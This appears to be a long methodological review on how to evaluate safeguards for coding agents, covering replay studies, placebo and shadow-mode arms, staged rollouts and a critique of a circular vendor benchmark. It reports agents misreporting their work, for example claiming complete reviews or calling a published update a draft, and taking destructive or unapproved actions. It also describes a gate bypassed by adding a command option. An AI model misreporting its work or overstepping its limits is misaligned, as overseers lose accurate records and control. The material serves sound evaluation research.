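| Left the stated number of skills out of date after adding one | Check before commit | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Quoted a decision that a later log entry had reversed | Written rule | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Put an em-dash, which his rules forbid, in a cover letter | Check before commit | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Wiped uncommitted notes with `git reset --hard` | Gate on shell commands | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
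| Greatly overestimated how long a task would take | Written rule | Declined the task | Declined the task |

Only the skill-count scenario gives positive evidence that a safeguard works. Without the check, the agent left at least one number out of date every time. In two runs with the check, it rejected the agent's first attempt and printed the offending lines, and the agent corrected them. In a third, the agent declined the task because of the deadline rule, so that run is excluded, leaving five runs to compare. The one-sided p-value is 0.10, which falls short of the usual standard. The result is more believable than the p-value alone would suggest, because the error message showed the agent exactly what to change.

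Three scenarios produced no failure in either condition. For two of them, the replay can't show whether the fix is still needed, because the agent never did anything for the safeguard to stop. In one, the agent wrote no em-dashes, so the check had nothing to reject. Both copies had a written ban on em-dashes, so the replay did not test the ban either. In the other, the agent never attempted the destructive reset. Instead it inspected the files, saved the uncommitted changes and resolved the problem. The gate is there to stop a command that an agent might run only one time in fifty, which a handful of runs could miss.

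In the scenario with the reversed decision, the replay removed a written rule and then created the situation the rule was meant for. The agent read the newest log entry first in all six runs, with or without the rule. That is some evidence that the model no longer needs the rule, but three successful runs without it are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 63%.

The time-estimate scenario measured nothing on this model. The repository was a snapshot from an earlier date, but the agent read the current date from the computer's clock, so old deadlines looked imminent and the deadline rule determined the result. Setting the clock back to the snapshot's date would avoid this problem when replaying old tasks.

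Hassanzadeh Aliabadi repeated the em-dash and time-estimate scenarios on other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of these, wrote one letter with an em-dash when the check was absent, and the letter went into the repository. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote one when the check was present, but the check rejected the commit and the agent removed the em-dash. The written rule on time estimates made no visible difference to Sonnet 4.5, which overestimated in two of three runs either way.

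The shell gate never fired in the replay, but session records show that in daily work it blocked 13 of 19 recursive deletions, which remove a folder and everything in it, and all four attempted force pushes. These counts don't show whether the 13 blocked deletions would have destroyed anything valuable, or whether the other 6 did. So neither the replay nor the session records show how much harm the gate prevented, even though it has the most serious job of the safeguards.

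Hassanzadeh Aliabadi concedes nearly all of this. He says that the em-dash and reset scenarios don't test whether their fixes are still needed, and that three runs cannot show that a failure is gone. He discloses that he designed the logging policy, wrote most of the fixes, chose the scenarios to replay, approved the answer key and settled every disagreement over coding. He also notes that the original incidents involved Claude Opus models and Google's Antigravity, while the main replay used Claude Sonnet. A failure might not have reappeared because the model was different, or because the reconstructed prompt lacked whatever had triggered it.

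His title is still a little stronger than his evidence. The evidence that a lesson can outlive its failure comes mainly from one rule and six runs. More evidence would be cheap to collect. The 30 runs took ten minutes and cost about $3.55, so doing 30 runs per condition instead of three would take less than two hours and cost about $36.

### How wrong an impression can be

Builders who don't run a comparison can judge whether the tool helps only by guessing what would have happened without it. The best measurement of how wrong such guesses can be concerns speed, not safety, and comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced developers to work on projects they had known for five years on average. The developers listed real tasks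 and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI tools on each task. They completed 246 tasks, reported the time each one took, and usually recorded their screens.

Developers defined the tasks before the coin toss, so they could not make a task bigger or smaller to suit its assigned condition.

Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. Before starting, they had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were further off, forecasting savings of 39% and 38%.

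These developers predicted fairly well which tasks would take longer, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. But they misjudged how AI changed those times, and got even the direction of the effect wrong. This is a problem for dogfooding, because a builder's main qualification as a tester is knowing the work well, and that knowledge did not prevent the developers' error.

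The measured slowdown is out of date, because the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far behind current models. The gap between what developers believed and what was measured may have persisted, but the evidence for it comes from 16 people, and METR (2026) knew of no other study that had both surveyed and experimentally measured the same group. It is unknown whether people misjudge safety by as much, but there is little reason to expect them to do better, since developers experience how long every task takes but can't observe a data loss that didn't happen.

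The way a question is asked also changes the answer. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

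Letting a model supply the missing comparison doesn't solve the problem. In February 2026, METR took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff and had a model estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same work without AI. Dividing those estimates by the time staff had spent gave time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. METR calls this a "soft upper bound", partly because people use AI where they expect it to help and do some tasks only because AI makes them quick. The model also tended to give longer times than people did when METR compared the two on 34 estimates. Several staff members guessed their own savings for a few days, and every guess was below the model's central estimate. A team that asked a model how much damage its gate had prevented would face the same difficulties and have even less to check the answer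 against.

METR's attempt to repeat the randomised trial shows how a popular tool can become hard to test. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial that began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. By then many developers did not want to do half their work without AI, and some declined to take part. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made these problems worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

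In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI among returning developers and 4% less among new ones, but both confidence intervals included zero. Becker and colleagues think the true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks missing from the study were the ones AI would have helped most.

Governance tools could easily run into the same trouble. Developers who trust a gate may refuse to hand over risky tasks if the gate might be off, and those who hate permission prompts may keep their urgent work out of the experiment. It is better to run the comparison before people form habits. Another option is to compare a new gate with the old one, so that nobody has to work without a gate. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compared AI models this way, randomly assigning participants to do the same task with either the newer Claude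 Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

### Agents' reports on their own work

Some of the evidence in a dogfooding evaluation may come from the agent itself. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi gave his agents standing permission to add log entries, and Carter had Claude compile his account. An agent's statement that it ran the tests or followed the rules is also a self-assessment, and often a poor one.

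In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real development sessions against the records of what the agents had done. Of these reports, 37.24% contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Most claims in a separate set, which agents had retracted after users challenged them, overstated success. One agent said it had fixed a database problem when its new code was discarding every command it was supposed to run.

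Asking an agent what it checked is not much of a safeguard. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, had twelve models review sets of files and report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 80.4% of those runs, it claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

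The same thing happens with rules. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which measures rule violations by agents, one agent published a status update without the required sign-off, notifying 6,412 email subscribers. The agent's final report listed the update as a draft awaiting approval. A ledger built from such reports would record the rule as working.

*The Compliance Gap* (2026) measures this as the share of cases in which an agent says it complied minus the share in which its action log shows it did. If an agent says it followed a procedure in 95 of 100 runs and the log shows it did in 60, the gap is 0.35.

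The gap between what an agent reports and what it does can distort a comparison as well as a single figure. Suppose an agent runs the tests in 60% of sessions, with or without a rules file. Without the file, it mentions running them in 50% of its reports. The file contains an instruction to confirm that the tests were run, and with it the agent says so in 90%. Anyone who scored the reports would credit the file with a 40-point improvement, even though the agent ran the tests no more often.

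The solution is to score the commands that ran and the state of the files afterwards, and to use the agent's report only to decide where to look. Admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests agents on building other agents, the records contradicted nine reports that claimed completion and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. The sample is small, but the pattern is a reason to spend most of the checking time on reports that claim success.

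### A stake in the result

Builders usually want their tool to work, because they sell it or have spent months on it. This can influence which incidents they write up, when they stop collecting results, and how they describe a mixed outcome, though it rarely leads them to invent data. Both developers who ran single-developer studies had something to promote, since Vasilopoulos published his framework for others to use and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi published a template. But Hassanzadeh Aliabadi mainly concluded that some of his own rules may no longer be needed, which is as awkward for him as Carter's audit was for Carter.

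Bringing in an outside tester helps, but less if the builder still controls the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an example, although it covers research speed rather than safeguards. Anthropic gave METR deep access but kept the right to redact non-public information. It then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from other AI developers. That may be a good reason, but readers have to take METR's reading of that evidence on trust.

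The agreement did let METR tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. A smaller team can do something similar at little expense by agreeing in advance to publish the result whatever it is, and by letting the outside evaluator choose the tasks and keep a copy of the data. Private material still limits what outsiders can check. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi offers other researchers an anonymised version of his ledger, but without his repository they can't check which failures are missing from it.

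## Choosing what to compare and what to randomise

In an experiment, some sessions run without the tool, so the builder does not have to guess what would have happened without it. But "without the tool" can mean several things, and the question being tested depends on which one the team chooses. A team whose tool consists of a rules file and a gate that enforces the same rules can choose from six experimental arms.

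The full tool gives the agent a rules file and a gate, and another arm can have the full tool minus one rule or check. In the no-tool arm, the agent gets neither the file nor the gate. In a text-only arm, it gets the rules file but no gate. In a placebo arm, it gets a file of the same length and format that contains none of the rules. In shadow mode, the agent gets the rules file, and the gate records its decisions without enforcing them.

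| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Full tool and no tool | Everything the tool does, including its side effects |
| Placebo and no tool | The effect of having any file at all |
| Text only and placebo | The effect of what the rules say |
| Full tool and text only | The effect of adding the gate |
| Full tool and shadow mode | The effect of the gate's blocks |
| Shadow mode and text only | Side effects of running the gate, such as delays |
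| Full tool and full tool minus one part | What that part adds to the rest |

Suppose that 10% of sessions cause harm with no tool, 8% with the placebo, 7% with text only and 3% with the full tool. The full tool lowers the rate of harm by seven percentage points. Two of those points come from having a file, one from the content of the rules and four from the gate. A team that compared only the full tool with no tool would see the total reduction but not what produced it, and might spend the next month refining the rules, which contribute only one point.

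Few teams need every arm. Comparing the full tool with no tool is enough to decide whether to keep it. The other arms matter when a team wants to know which part to improve, or when it claims that its particular rules cause the benefit.

### Whether the content of the rules matters

The best argument for a placebo comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*. They collected 679 rules files from GitHub and ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 more than 5,000 times, changing only the rules file between arms. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports where the agent's fix has to pass the project's tests.

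With no rules, the agent solved 50.0% of the 58 tasks used in the main comparison. It solved 63.8% with rules that experts had curated, and also with three files picked at random from other people's projects. Rules from the wrong field, such as advice on the web framework React for a Python bug, gave 58.6%, slightly more than rules from the right field (56.9%). Someone who compared only the curated rules with no rules would have attributed the whole gain of 13.8 percentage points to the experts' advice.

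Zhang and colleagues think any structured set of instructions nudges the model to work more carefully. That may be right, but their random files were not a true placebo, because real rules files often contain general advice, such as running the tests, that could help on any project. In another arm, they shuffled the sentences of popular files, which left each rule readable. As a sharper test, they suggest comparing a full file with a single sentence such as "follow best practices".

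The gain itself is also uncertain. No single comparison with the no-rules arm reached statistical significance, and random rules came closest (p = 0.077). All seven kinds of file beat having no rules. That would happen by luck less than 1% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they all used the same 58 runs without rules, so one unlucky set of runs would have made every file look good. In a second experiment, which averaged three sets of runs, the agent solved 60.3% of the same tasks without rules. The curated and random files are only 3.5 points above that figure, one other kind of file is level with it and four are below it.

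Zhang and colleagues also chose the 58 tasks selectively, keeping only those that the agent had solved once or twice in three attempts without rules, because tasks it always or never solved would give them little information. The 13.8-point gain on this subset amounts to eight more tasks solved. If rules make no difference to the other 442 tasks, the gain over the whole benchmark is 1.6 points.

Finally, the study measured task success, not safety. A random file might make an agent more careful about fixing bugs, but it won't include safety information such as which database holds customer data. The study is a good reason to include a placebo, but it is weak evidence about whether the content of safety rules matters.

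A placebo also has to match the real file in length. In *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026), which tested how small models repair code, the prompts in one comparison differed in three ways: whether they included the failed code, whether they included an instruction about the failure, and how long they were (1,290 characters on average instead of 406). The researchers added an arm with only the instruction and detected no effect. They still could not separate the effect of the code from that of the extra length, and made no claim about it.

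### Removing one part at a time

Zhang and colleagues also started with 18 curated rules and removed them one at a time, on 35 tasks. Removing "do not refactor unrelated code" lowered the success rate by 20 points. Removing any of 11 other rules changed it by five points or less, and removing any of another four, including one to follow the existing code style, raised it by more than five.

The paper's title comes from a pattern in these results. The three rules that helped by more than five points were all prohibitions, and the four that hurt were all instructions to do something. But the pattern loses statistical significance if the cut-off is seven points instead of five, and the 20-point result would not remain significant after correcting for the 18 rules tested.

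Removing a part shows what it adds to the other parts, which can differ from what it does alone. In one pair of rules, the first rule alone cut the success rate by 17 points, and adding the second returned the rate to its level without rules. A team that removed the second rule would conclude that it raised the success rate by 17 points, when it had only offset the harm from the first.

### The same rules as text and as code

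*From Prompts to Contracts* (Ahn and Kim, 2026) kept the model and the rules the same and changed only how the system enforced the rules. The system writes investment briefings about Korean companies, and the rules banned giving advice to buy or sell and revealing internal records. The same design applies directly to coding assistants.

In the prompt-only arm, the model received the rules as text, and its answer went straight to the reader. In the external-guardrail arm, a separate filter could pass, edit or refuse the answer. In the built-in arm, code checked the answer and, if it failed, replaced it with one assembled from verified facts. Each arm had 120 runs, 30 of which used bait requests that asked for a forbidden answer.

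| Arm | Violations that reached the reader | Ordinary requests refused | Bait requests blocked | Runs with a useful answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 30 | 0 | 0 | 120 of 120 |
| External guardrail | 0 | 4 | 28 | 88 of 120 |
| Built-in checks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 of 120 |

Written rules alone failed on every bait request, while both kinds of enforcement stopped every violation. This is strong evidence that a written rule was not enough for Claude Sonnet 4, now an old model, when a user asked it outright to break the rule. It doesn't show how often violations would happen in normal use, since the 90 ordinary prompt-only runs had none. Every arm included the written rules, so the experiment also can't show whether they prevented any violations.

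Ahn and Kim conclude that only built-in checks kept the system both safe and useful. But their built-in checks also had a substitute answer ready when a check failed, and their external guardrail did not. All 32 runs that the guardrail lost were runs it blocked. An external guardrail with the same substitute answers might have done just as well, and a fourth arm would have shown whether it did.

*ContextCov* (2026) describes a tool for coding agents that turns a rules file into checks a computer can run. Compliance was 88.3% with the tool and 67.0% with the same rules as prompt text, according to figures cited in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*.

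### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the tool runs in the control arm without showing its output, so researchers can take the same measurements in both arms. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes how Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya, used shadow mode to test an AI system that checks clinicians' decisions and shows a red alert for a serious problem. Penda gave the system to a random half of the clinicians in each clinic. For the other half, the system ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown.

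Penda could therefore compare the share of visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. In the first month, the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the alerts. With a log from those clinicians alone, Penda would have seen plenty of alerts but not how little they were changing. Penda reviewed the alerts, found them mostly sound, and began coaching clinicians to act on them, after which the rate fell substantially. The lower rate meant that clinicians were meeting the AI system's criteria more often, but it didn't measure whether patients were getting better.

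Shadow mode also can't show how a block would change the rest of a coding agent's session. If the real gate would have blocked the agent's fifth action, shadow mode lets that action through, and the session continues differently from how it would have under the real gate. The first would-be block in each session is a fair record of what the gate would do, but later ones may not be, so a total of all would-be blocks can be badly wrong.

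### Several questions in one experiment

A team that wants to test a rules file and a gate could run two experiments. A factorial design answers both questions with one set of runs by combining every version of one factor with every version of the other. Here is a made-up example with 100 runs in each cell:

| Runs that caused harm | No gate | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| No rules file | 20% | 4% |
| Rules file | 12% | 3% |

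All 400 runs help estimate both the effect of the file (200 with it, 200 without) and the effect of the gate. Two separate experiments of that size would take 800 runs. The design also shows whether the factors interact. The file reduces harm by eight points without the gate but by only one point with it, presumably because the gate catches most of the same actions. The average reduction of 4.5 points is therefore a poor estimate of the file's effect in either case.

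The number of combinations grows quickly as more features are tested. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, studied four features of a rules file: its length (four versions), the position of the key instruction (five), how the project's instructions were divided among files (three), and whether another file contradicted the instruction (two). That makes 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 = 120 combinations. McMillan tested a selected set of 24, an approach called a fractional factorial design, with 50 sessions for each. Another 450 sessions on a second codebase and two other models brought the total to 1,650.

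Eleven of the 24 conditions changed one feature and kept the others at a standard setting. Another 12, in three blocks of four, crossed two features, and one had no rules file. One block, for example, put the instruction in the middle or at the end of the file, each with and without a contradiction, so its 200 sessions could be used to study both position and contradiction. This design saved sessions, but it provides no evidence about most of the 96 or so combinations it left out, and it could not estimate how all four features act together.

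The key instruction told Claude Code to begin every new or changed function with the comment `// @tracked`. McMillan chose it because no agent would write it by chance. It appeared in 0 of 524 functions in the arm without a rules file, compared with 67.7% under the standard file. The no-file arm is even more important for most real rules, because an agent may, for example, run the tests without being told to. *Harness-IF* (2026), a benchmark with a library of 642 rules, labels each by whether it matches what agents already do unprompted.

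None of the four features had a detectable effect on compliance. Across file lengths, for example, compliance varied between 60.0% and 67.7%, with no steady trend. The task mattered much more, with compliance at 71.3% when the agent built a new dashboard and 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. McMillan ran every task ten times in each condition. If one file length had instead been tested mostly on the sidebar task, it would have looked much worse than the others because of the task.

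### What to randomise

An evaluation can randomise single runs, tasks, repositories, developers or whole teams. Smaller units give more independent comparisons for the same number of sessions, but they make it easier for the tool to affect sessions that are supposed to run without it, which is called leakage or contamination.

| Unit | What one coin toss decides | How the arms can leak |
|---|---|---|
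| Run | One attempt at a saved task | Files or agent memory left by an earlier run |
| Task | One new piece of work | The same developer works in both arms and learns the rules |
| Repository | All work on one project | Developers move between projects, or projects share code |
| Developer | All of one person's sessions | Colleagues in the other arm change the same repository |
| Team | All of one team's work | Teams share staff, code or servers |

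The treatment leaks between sessions that share a repository because changes made in one session remain for the next. A rules file committed to the repository reaches every session, so anyone who randomises by run or task has to add it at the start of each session assigned to have it and leave it out of the rest. The treatment also leaks if the agent saves notes between sessions. After the gate blocks a force push, the agent may note that force pushes fail in this project and then avoid them when the gate is off.

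When an experiment randomises by session, developers can carry what they learn from one session into the next. Suppose a gate cuts harmful sessions from 10% to 4%, but developers who have seen it block things start to write safer requests everywhere, so the rate in their sessions without the gate falls to 7%. The experiment will find an effect of three percentage points when the true one is six. Randomising by developer would prevent most of this leakage, as long as the developers in one arm don't coach those in the other.

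A replay can safely randomise individual runs, because every run starts from a fresh copy and no developer is involved. METR randomised tasks in its trial of developer speed, so each developer worked in both arms. Doing so would be riskier if developers learn from the gate what to avoid, because they could apply those lessons to tasks in the control arm.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) later tested Penda's alert system in live work, in a trial reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomised 103 clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician could not realistically switch between working with and without the system. They still had to exclude 306 patients who had seen clinicians from both arms.

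Randomising clinicians instead of patients also left the arms uneven. One clinic contributed 24 patients to the arm without AI and 329 to the arm with it. Treatment failed slightly more often with AI (2.2% of patients) than without it (2.0%). After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts rated the notes and treatment plans in the AI arm more highly, but the trial did not clearly show that patients' health improved.

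Teams can reduce such imbalances by pairing similar units and tossing a coin to choose which unit in each pair gets the tool. For example, they could pair the repositories of two similarly sized payment services and add the gate to one of them.

### What to hold fixed

Randomisation can't remove a difference that is built into an arm. If every session with the gate also runs a newer model, running more sessions won't separate the gate's effect from the model's. At a minimum, every arm should have the same model version, prompts, permissions, clock, network and starting repository state.

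McMillan's procedure is worth copying. Before each session, a script reset the repository to the same commit and added that condition's files. The script also recorded the exact model and a digital fingerprint of each rules file. McMillan pinned Claude Code to one version, in an isolated installation that could not update itself.

McMillan had to use a newer version of Claude Code for one model, Claude Opus 4.7, and that version turned on an extra thinking feature by default. Opus 4.7 followed the instruction in 82.0% of functions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 67.7%. The gap could come from the model, the feature or both, and McMillan does not attribute it to the model.

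Updates can change which arm a session is in. In McMillan's experiment, Claude Code did not read AGENTS.md by default, so he had to import the file explicitly. Claude Code began to support AGENTS.md on 18 September 2026, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026). A no-rules arm in a repository containing that file could have become a rules arm after an update.

Rules can also come from outside the repository. Claude Code loads a user's personal rules before the project's and may follow either when the two conflict, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). A developer who removes the project's rules file may therefore still be comparing one set of rules with another. Using a clean user account for each run avoids this.

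Permissions also need to match across arms, because if sessions without the gate skip permission prompts too, the comparison measures two safeguards at once. The clock matters because an agent can read today's date and act on it, as the replay with old deadlines showed. Packages and web pages change from week to week, so it helps to serve saved copies. A hosted model's behaviour can also change without a new version number. Running sessions from all arms in random order, instead of finishing one arm before starting the next, spreads any such change across the arms.

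Checking that the arms differ as intended is also worthwhile. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a scripting mistake left the gate on in the arms meant to run without it, at three of the four boundaries tested. A simple precaution is to start each batch with a harmless command that the gate should block, and to confirm that the command fails only in the arms meant to have the gate on.

### Rollouts on live work

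Some tools can only be tested properly in live use. The effect of a permission prompt depends on how people respond to it when they are busy, and the effect of a review process depends on a whole team. If the company plans to introduce such a tool anyway, it can randomise the order in which teams get it. With 12 teams, four chosen at random might get the tool in January, four in February and the last four in March. The teams still waiting in January and February are the comparison group.

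Teams should be compared with each other in the same month. Comparing each team with its own past would bring back the problem that models and workloads change over time. A staged rollout also provides little evidence about effects that take longer to appear than the last team waits for the tool.

If teams have already chosen when to adopt a tool, difference-in-differences is the usual fallback. It compares the change among adopters with the change among similar teams that did not adopt:

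$$\text{effect} = (A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

Here $A$ is the adopters' average and $C$ is the comparison group's. If incidents per 1,000 sessions fall from 12 to 7 among adopters and from 8 to 6 in the comparison group, the estimate is $-5 - (-2) = -3$. The method accounts for adopters starting out worse and for anything that improved both groups equally, such as a better model. It relies on the parallel trends assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool.

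*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used this method to study the code editor Cursor. The researchers found 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, and dated each adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file. They compared these with 1,380 projects that had not adopted it but had the same main programming language and similar activity over the previous six months.

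They then fitted a model to the months without Cursor, used it to predict how each adopter would have developed without the editor, and compared the prediction with what happened. Lines of code added rose by 29% on average, but nearly all of that increase came in the first two months. Warnings from a code-checking program rose by 30% and code complexity by 42%, and both stayed high. A simple before-and-after study that stopped after a month would have found a rise in productivity but missed most of the decline in code quality.

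Nobody can test the parallel trends assumption directly. He et al. checked whether trends in the two groups already differed between six and two months before adoption, and found no significant difference. That makes the assumption more believable, but a project might have adopted Cursor just as it began a major rewrite, which would raise complexity with or without the editor. Many projects in both groups probably used other AI tools too, so the study estimates what Cursor added to ordinary practice in 2024 and 2025, not the overall effect of using AI.

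Another limitation for someone testing a governance tool is that the study can't separate the effects of the rules from those of the editor. It counted a project as an adopter only if the project had committed a configuration file, which was typically a set of rules for the agent.

The method is also weaker for safeguards than for editors, because of regression to the mean. If a team adopts a safeguard after a bad month, its incidents will tend to fall anyway, and a comparison group that had an ordinary month won't show the same fall. Matching teams on recent incidents, as well as size and activity, would help. Rolling out the safeguard to teams in a random order avoids the problem, so a random order is worth requesting before the rollout begins.

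### When nobody should go without the safeguard

It is usually fine to withhold an unproven tool for a few weeks if a mistake would waste an afternoon's work. Penda's rollout had higher stakes because it involved patients. An ethics committee approved the study without requiring extra consent from them, partly because they would have received the same care during the phased rollout anyway. Penda also reviewed any case in which a patient came to harm. Staged rollouts are easier to justify when the company can't give everyone the tool at once and nobody loses protection they already had.

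Withholding a safeguard is unacceptable when a failure could do serious, irreversible damage, especially to customers or others who never agreed to the experiment. It is also unacceptable if a law or contract requires the safeguard, or if good evidence shows that it prevents such damage. Switching off the gate on a live payments database to measure how many records are lost would be indefensible. Shadow mode on that database would be no better, because the gate would log destructive commands but still let them run.

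The team can instead run the experiment in a test environment isolated from real systems. A mock service accepts and records the agent's requests without carrying them out, so an attempted payment or mass email harms nobody. The team can also give the agent a disposable copy of the repository and database, filled with invented customer data, then measure any damage and delete the copy.

In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) tested an assistant for electricity grid operators with and without its governance layer, using a simulation of the Greek transmission network. With the layer on, no action that needed an operator's approval went ahead without it in 1,416 runs across four models. With the layer removed, one of those models carried out such actions without approval in all 45 runs that called for them. Testing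 the assistant without the layer on the real grid would have been irresponsible. The 45 out of 45 result is less dramatic than it sounds, because removing the layer also removed the approval step, and the figure doesn't show how many of the actions an operator would have refused.

Simulated tests can estimate what a safeguard does when a hazard comes up, but a team still needs its logs to estimate how often hazards come up in real work. An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that the test database is fake.

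On live systems, evaluators can compare two versions of the tool, such as the current gate and a stricter one, so that every session has some protection. This shows which version is better, but a tie could mean that both work equally well or that neither works. Evaluators can also keep backups and server-side restrictions on in both arms and randomise only the new tool. This measures what the tool adds to the team's existing protection, which is normally what the team needs to know when deciding whether to adopt it.

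## Choosing tasks and outcomes the tool does not define

Randomisation makes the arms comparable, but the measurement is still circular if the tool defines the outcome. Suppose a team's policy forbids `DROP TABLE`, a command that deletes a database table, and its gate blocks every `DROP TABLE`. If the team counts a violation whenever a forbidden command runs, the arm with the gate will have none by definition, whatever the agent does. The count would be zero even if the agent destroyed the same data with a different command, or if the policy banned something harmless, such as commands containing the letter q.

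### Microsoft's 26.67% and 0.00%

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source package that checks each action an agent proposes against a written policy. It works with many kinds of agent, including Claude Code. The project's introduction, *Agent Governance Toolkit*, once gave a policy violation rate of 26.67% with safety instructions in a prompt and 0.00% with the toolkit.

The first figure also appears in Microsoft's *Securing MCP*, an April 2026 post about the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The test had 60 prompts, 45 adversarial and 15 valid. With written instructions as the only safeguard, Microsoft reports, "more than one in four adversarial scenarios succeeded", which fits 12 of 45. But the post doesn't name the model, explain how success was judged, or give the number of attempts at each prompt. It also omits the other half of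 the comparison, the result with the toolkit.

Microsoft's *Benchmark* contains the other half. It documents a test with the same numbers of adversarial and valid prompts and the same 26.67%, so it is very probably the same test. Twelve forbidden requests got through with written instructions and none with the gate.

According to that documentation, however, the baseline "simulates an LLM with a safety prompt". Both arms took an average of 0.02 milliseconds per request, whereas a real language model usually needs hundreds of milliseconds or more, so the baseline was probably a short program written to imitate a model. If so, the 26.67% depends on how the programmer made the imitation behave and is not evidence about any real model. The documented catch rates also don't quite match the result. They are about 80% for direct violations and 30% for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of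 its rules). With 15 prompts of each kind, that would mean 13 or 14 misses before counting the 15 prompts that used social engineering.

The 0.00% result is circular because the test counted as prohibited whatever the gate was set to refuse. The hypothesis was that the gate would block every prohibited action "defined in the Constraint Graph", which is the tool's own record of what it permits. The gate allowed only read-only database queries and file reads from one folder. The absence of false blocks is almost as predictable, because the 15 valid requests were for reading data, reading files and listing folders, which would not be enough for a coding assistant to fix a bug.

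The test is older than the toolkit, since *Agent Control Plane* (2025), the documentation of an earlier package, reports the same results. Siddique, the package's creator, gives 26.7% and 0.0% in *The Agent Control Plane* but mentions 50 adversarial prompts. No whole number of prompts out of 50 comes to 26.7%, so 45 is presumably right. Siddique is now on the toolkit's team, so this is another case of a builder testing his own tool. The package's documentation also lists p-values, confidence intervals and a power analysis, but none of these can show less harm when the number being tested is fixed by definition.

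Microsoft has since toned down some of its claims. In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2026) wrote that one component "ensures zero policy violations" during model training. A later introduction, copied in Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit* (2026), describes the same component as applying "violation penalties". That version also omits the 26.67% and 0.00% figures and instead cites published attacks on real models.

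### What such tests do establish

These tests do check whether enforcement works as specified, and it doesn't always. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's gate would have failed such a test, because adding an option to a forbidden `git reset --hard` got the command past it. The toolkit's later introduction lists 992 conformance tests, which compare the code with its written specification. A gate should have similar tests before anyone installs it. Microsoft's advice not to treat instructions as a security boundary has better support elsewhere, such as Ahn and Kim's experiment, in which written rules failed on all 30 bait requests.

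So 0 of 45 means the gate passed 45 software tests. It doesn't show how much damage the gate would prevent, and it tests enforcement on only one action at a time. Microsoft acknowledges that the toolkit does not yet recognise a harmful sequence of individually allowed actions. For example, an agent might read a customer table with a permitted query and then send the contents to a public channel with a permitted message. A count of forbidden actions would show zero violations for that session.

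To make the test informative, Microsoft could give a real model a disposable database in both arms and compare the database's final contents with what they should be. A lost or exposed record would count as harm, whatever command caused it. The valid requests would include adding a column or deleting old test rows, so that the test could also show whether the gate wrongly blocks them.

### Removing the monitor

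The same problem can affect experiments that remove one part of a tool. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a governance layer for robots in 1,000 simulated trials per method. The layer checks each action before it starts and monitors it while it runs. Two comparison methods had the same checks beforehand but no monitor, and they detected 0% of the violations that arose while an action was running, compared with 61.3% for the full layer.

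A system with no monitor can't detect anything, so its detection rate was bound to be zero. The monitor's 61.3% detection rate is more informative because it could have been higher or lower. It means the monitor missed nearly two in five of the violations the researchers introduced.

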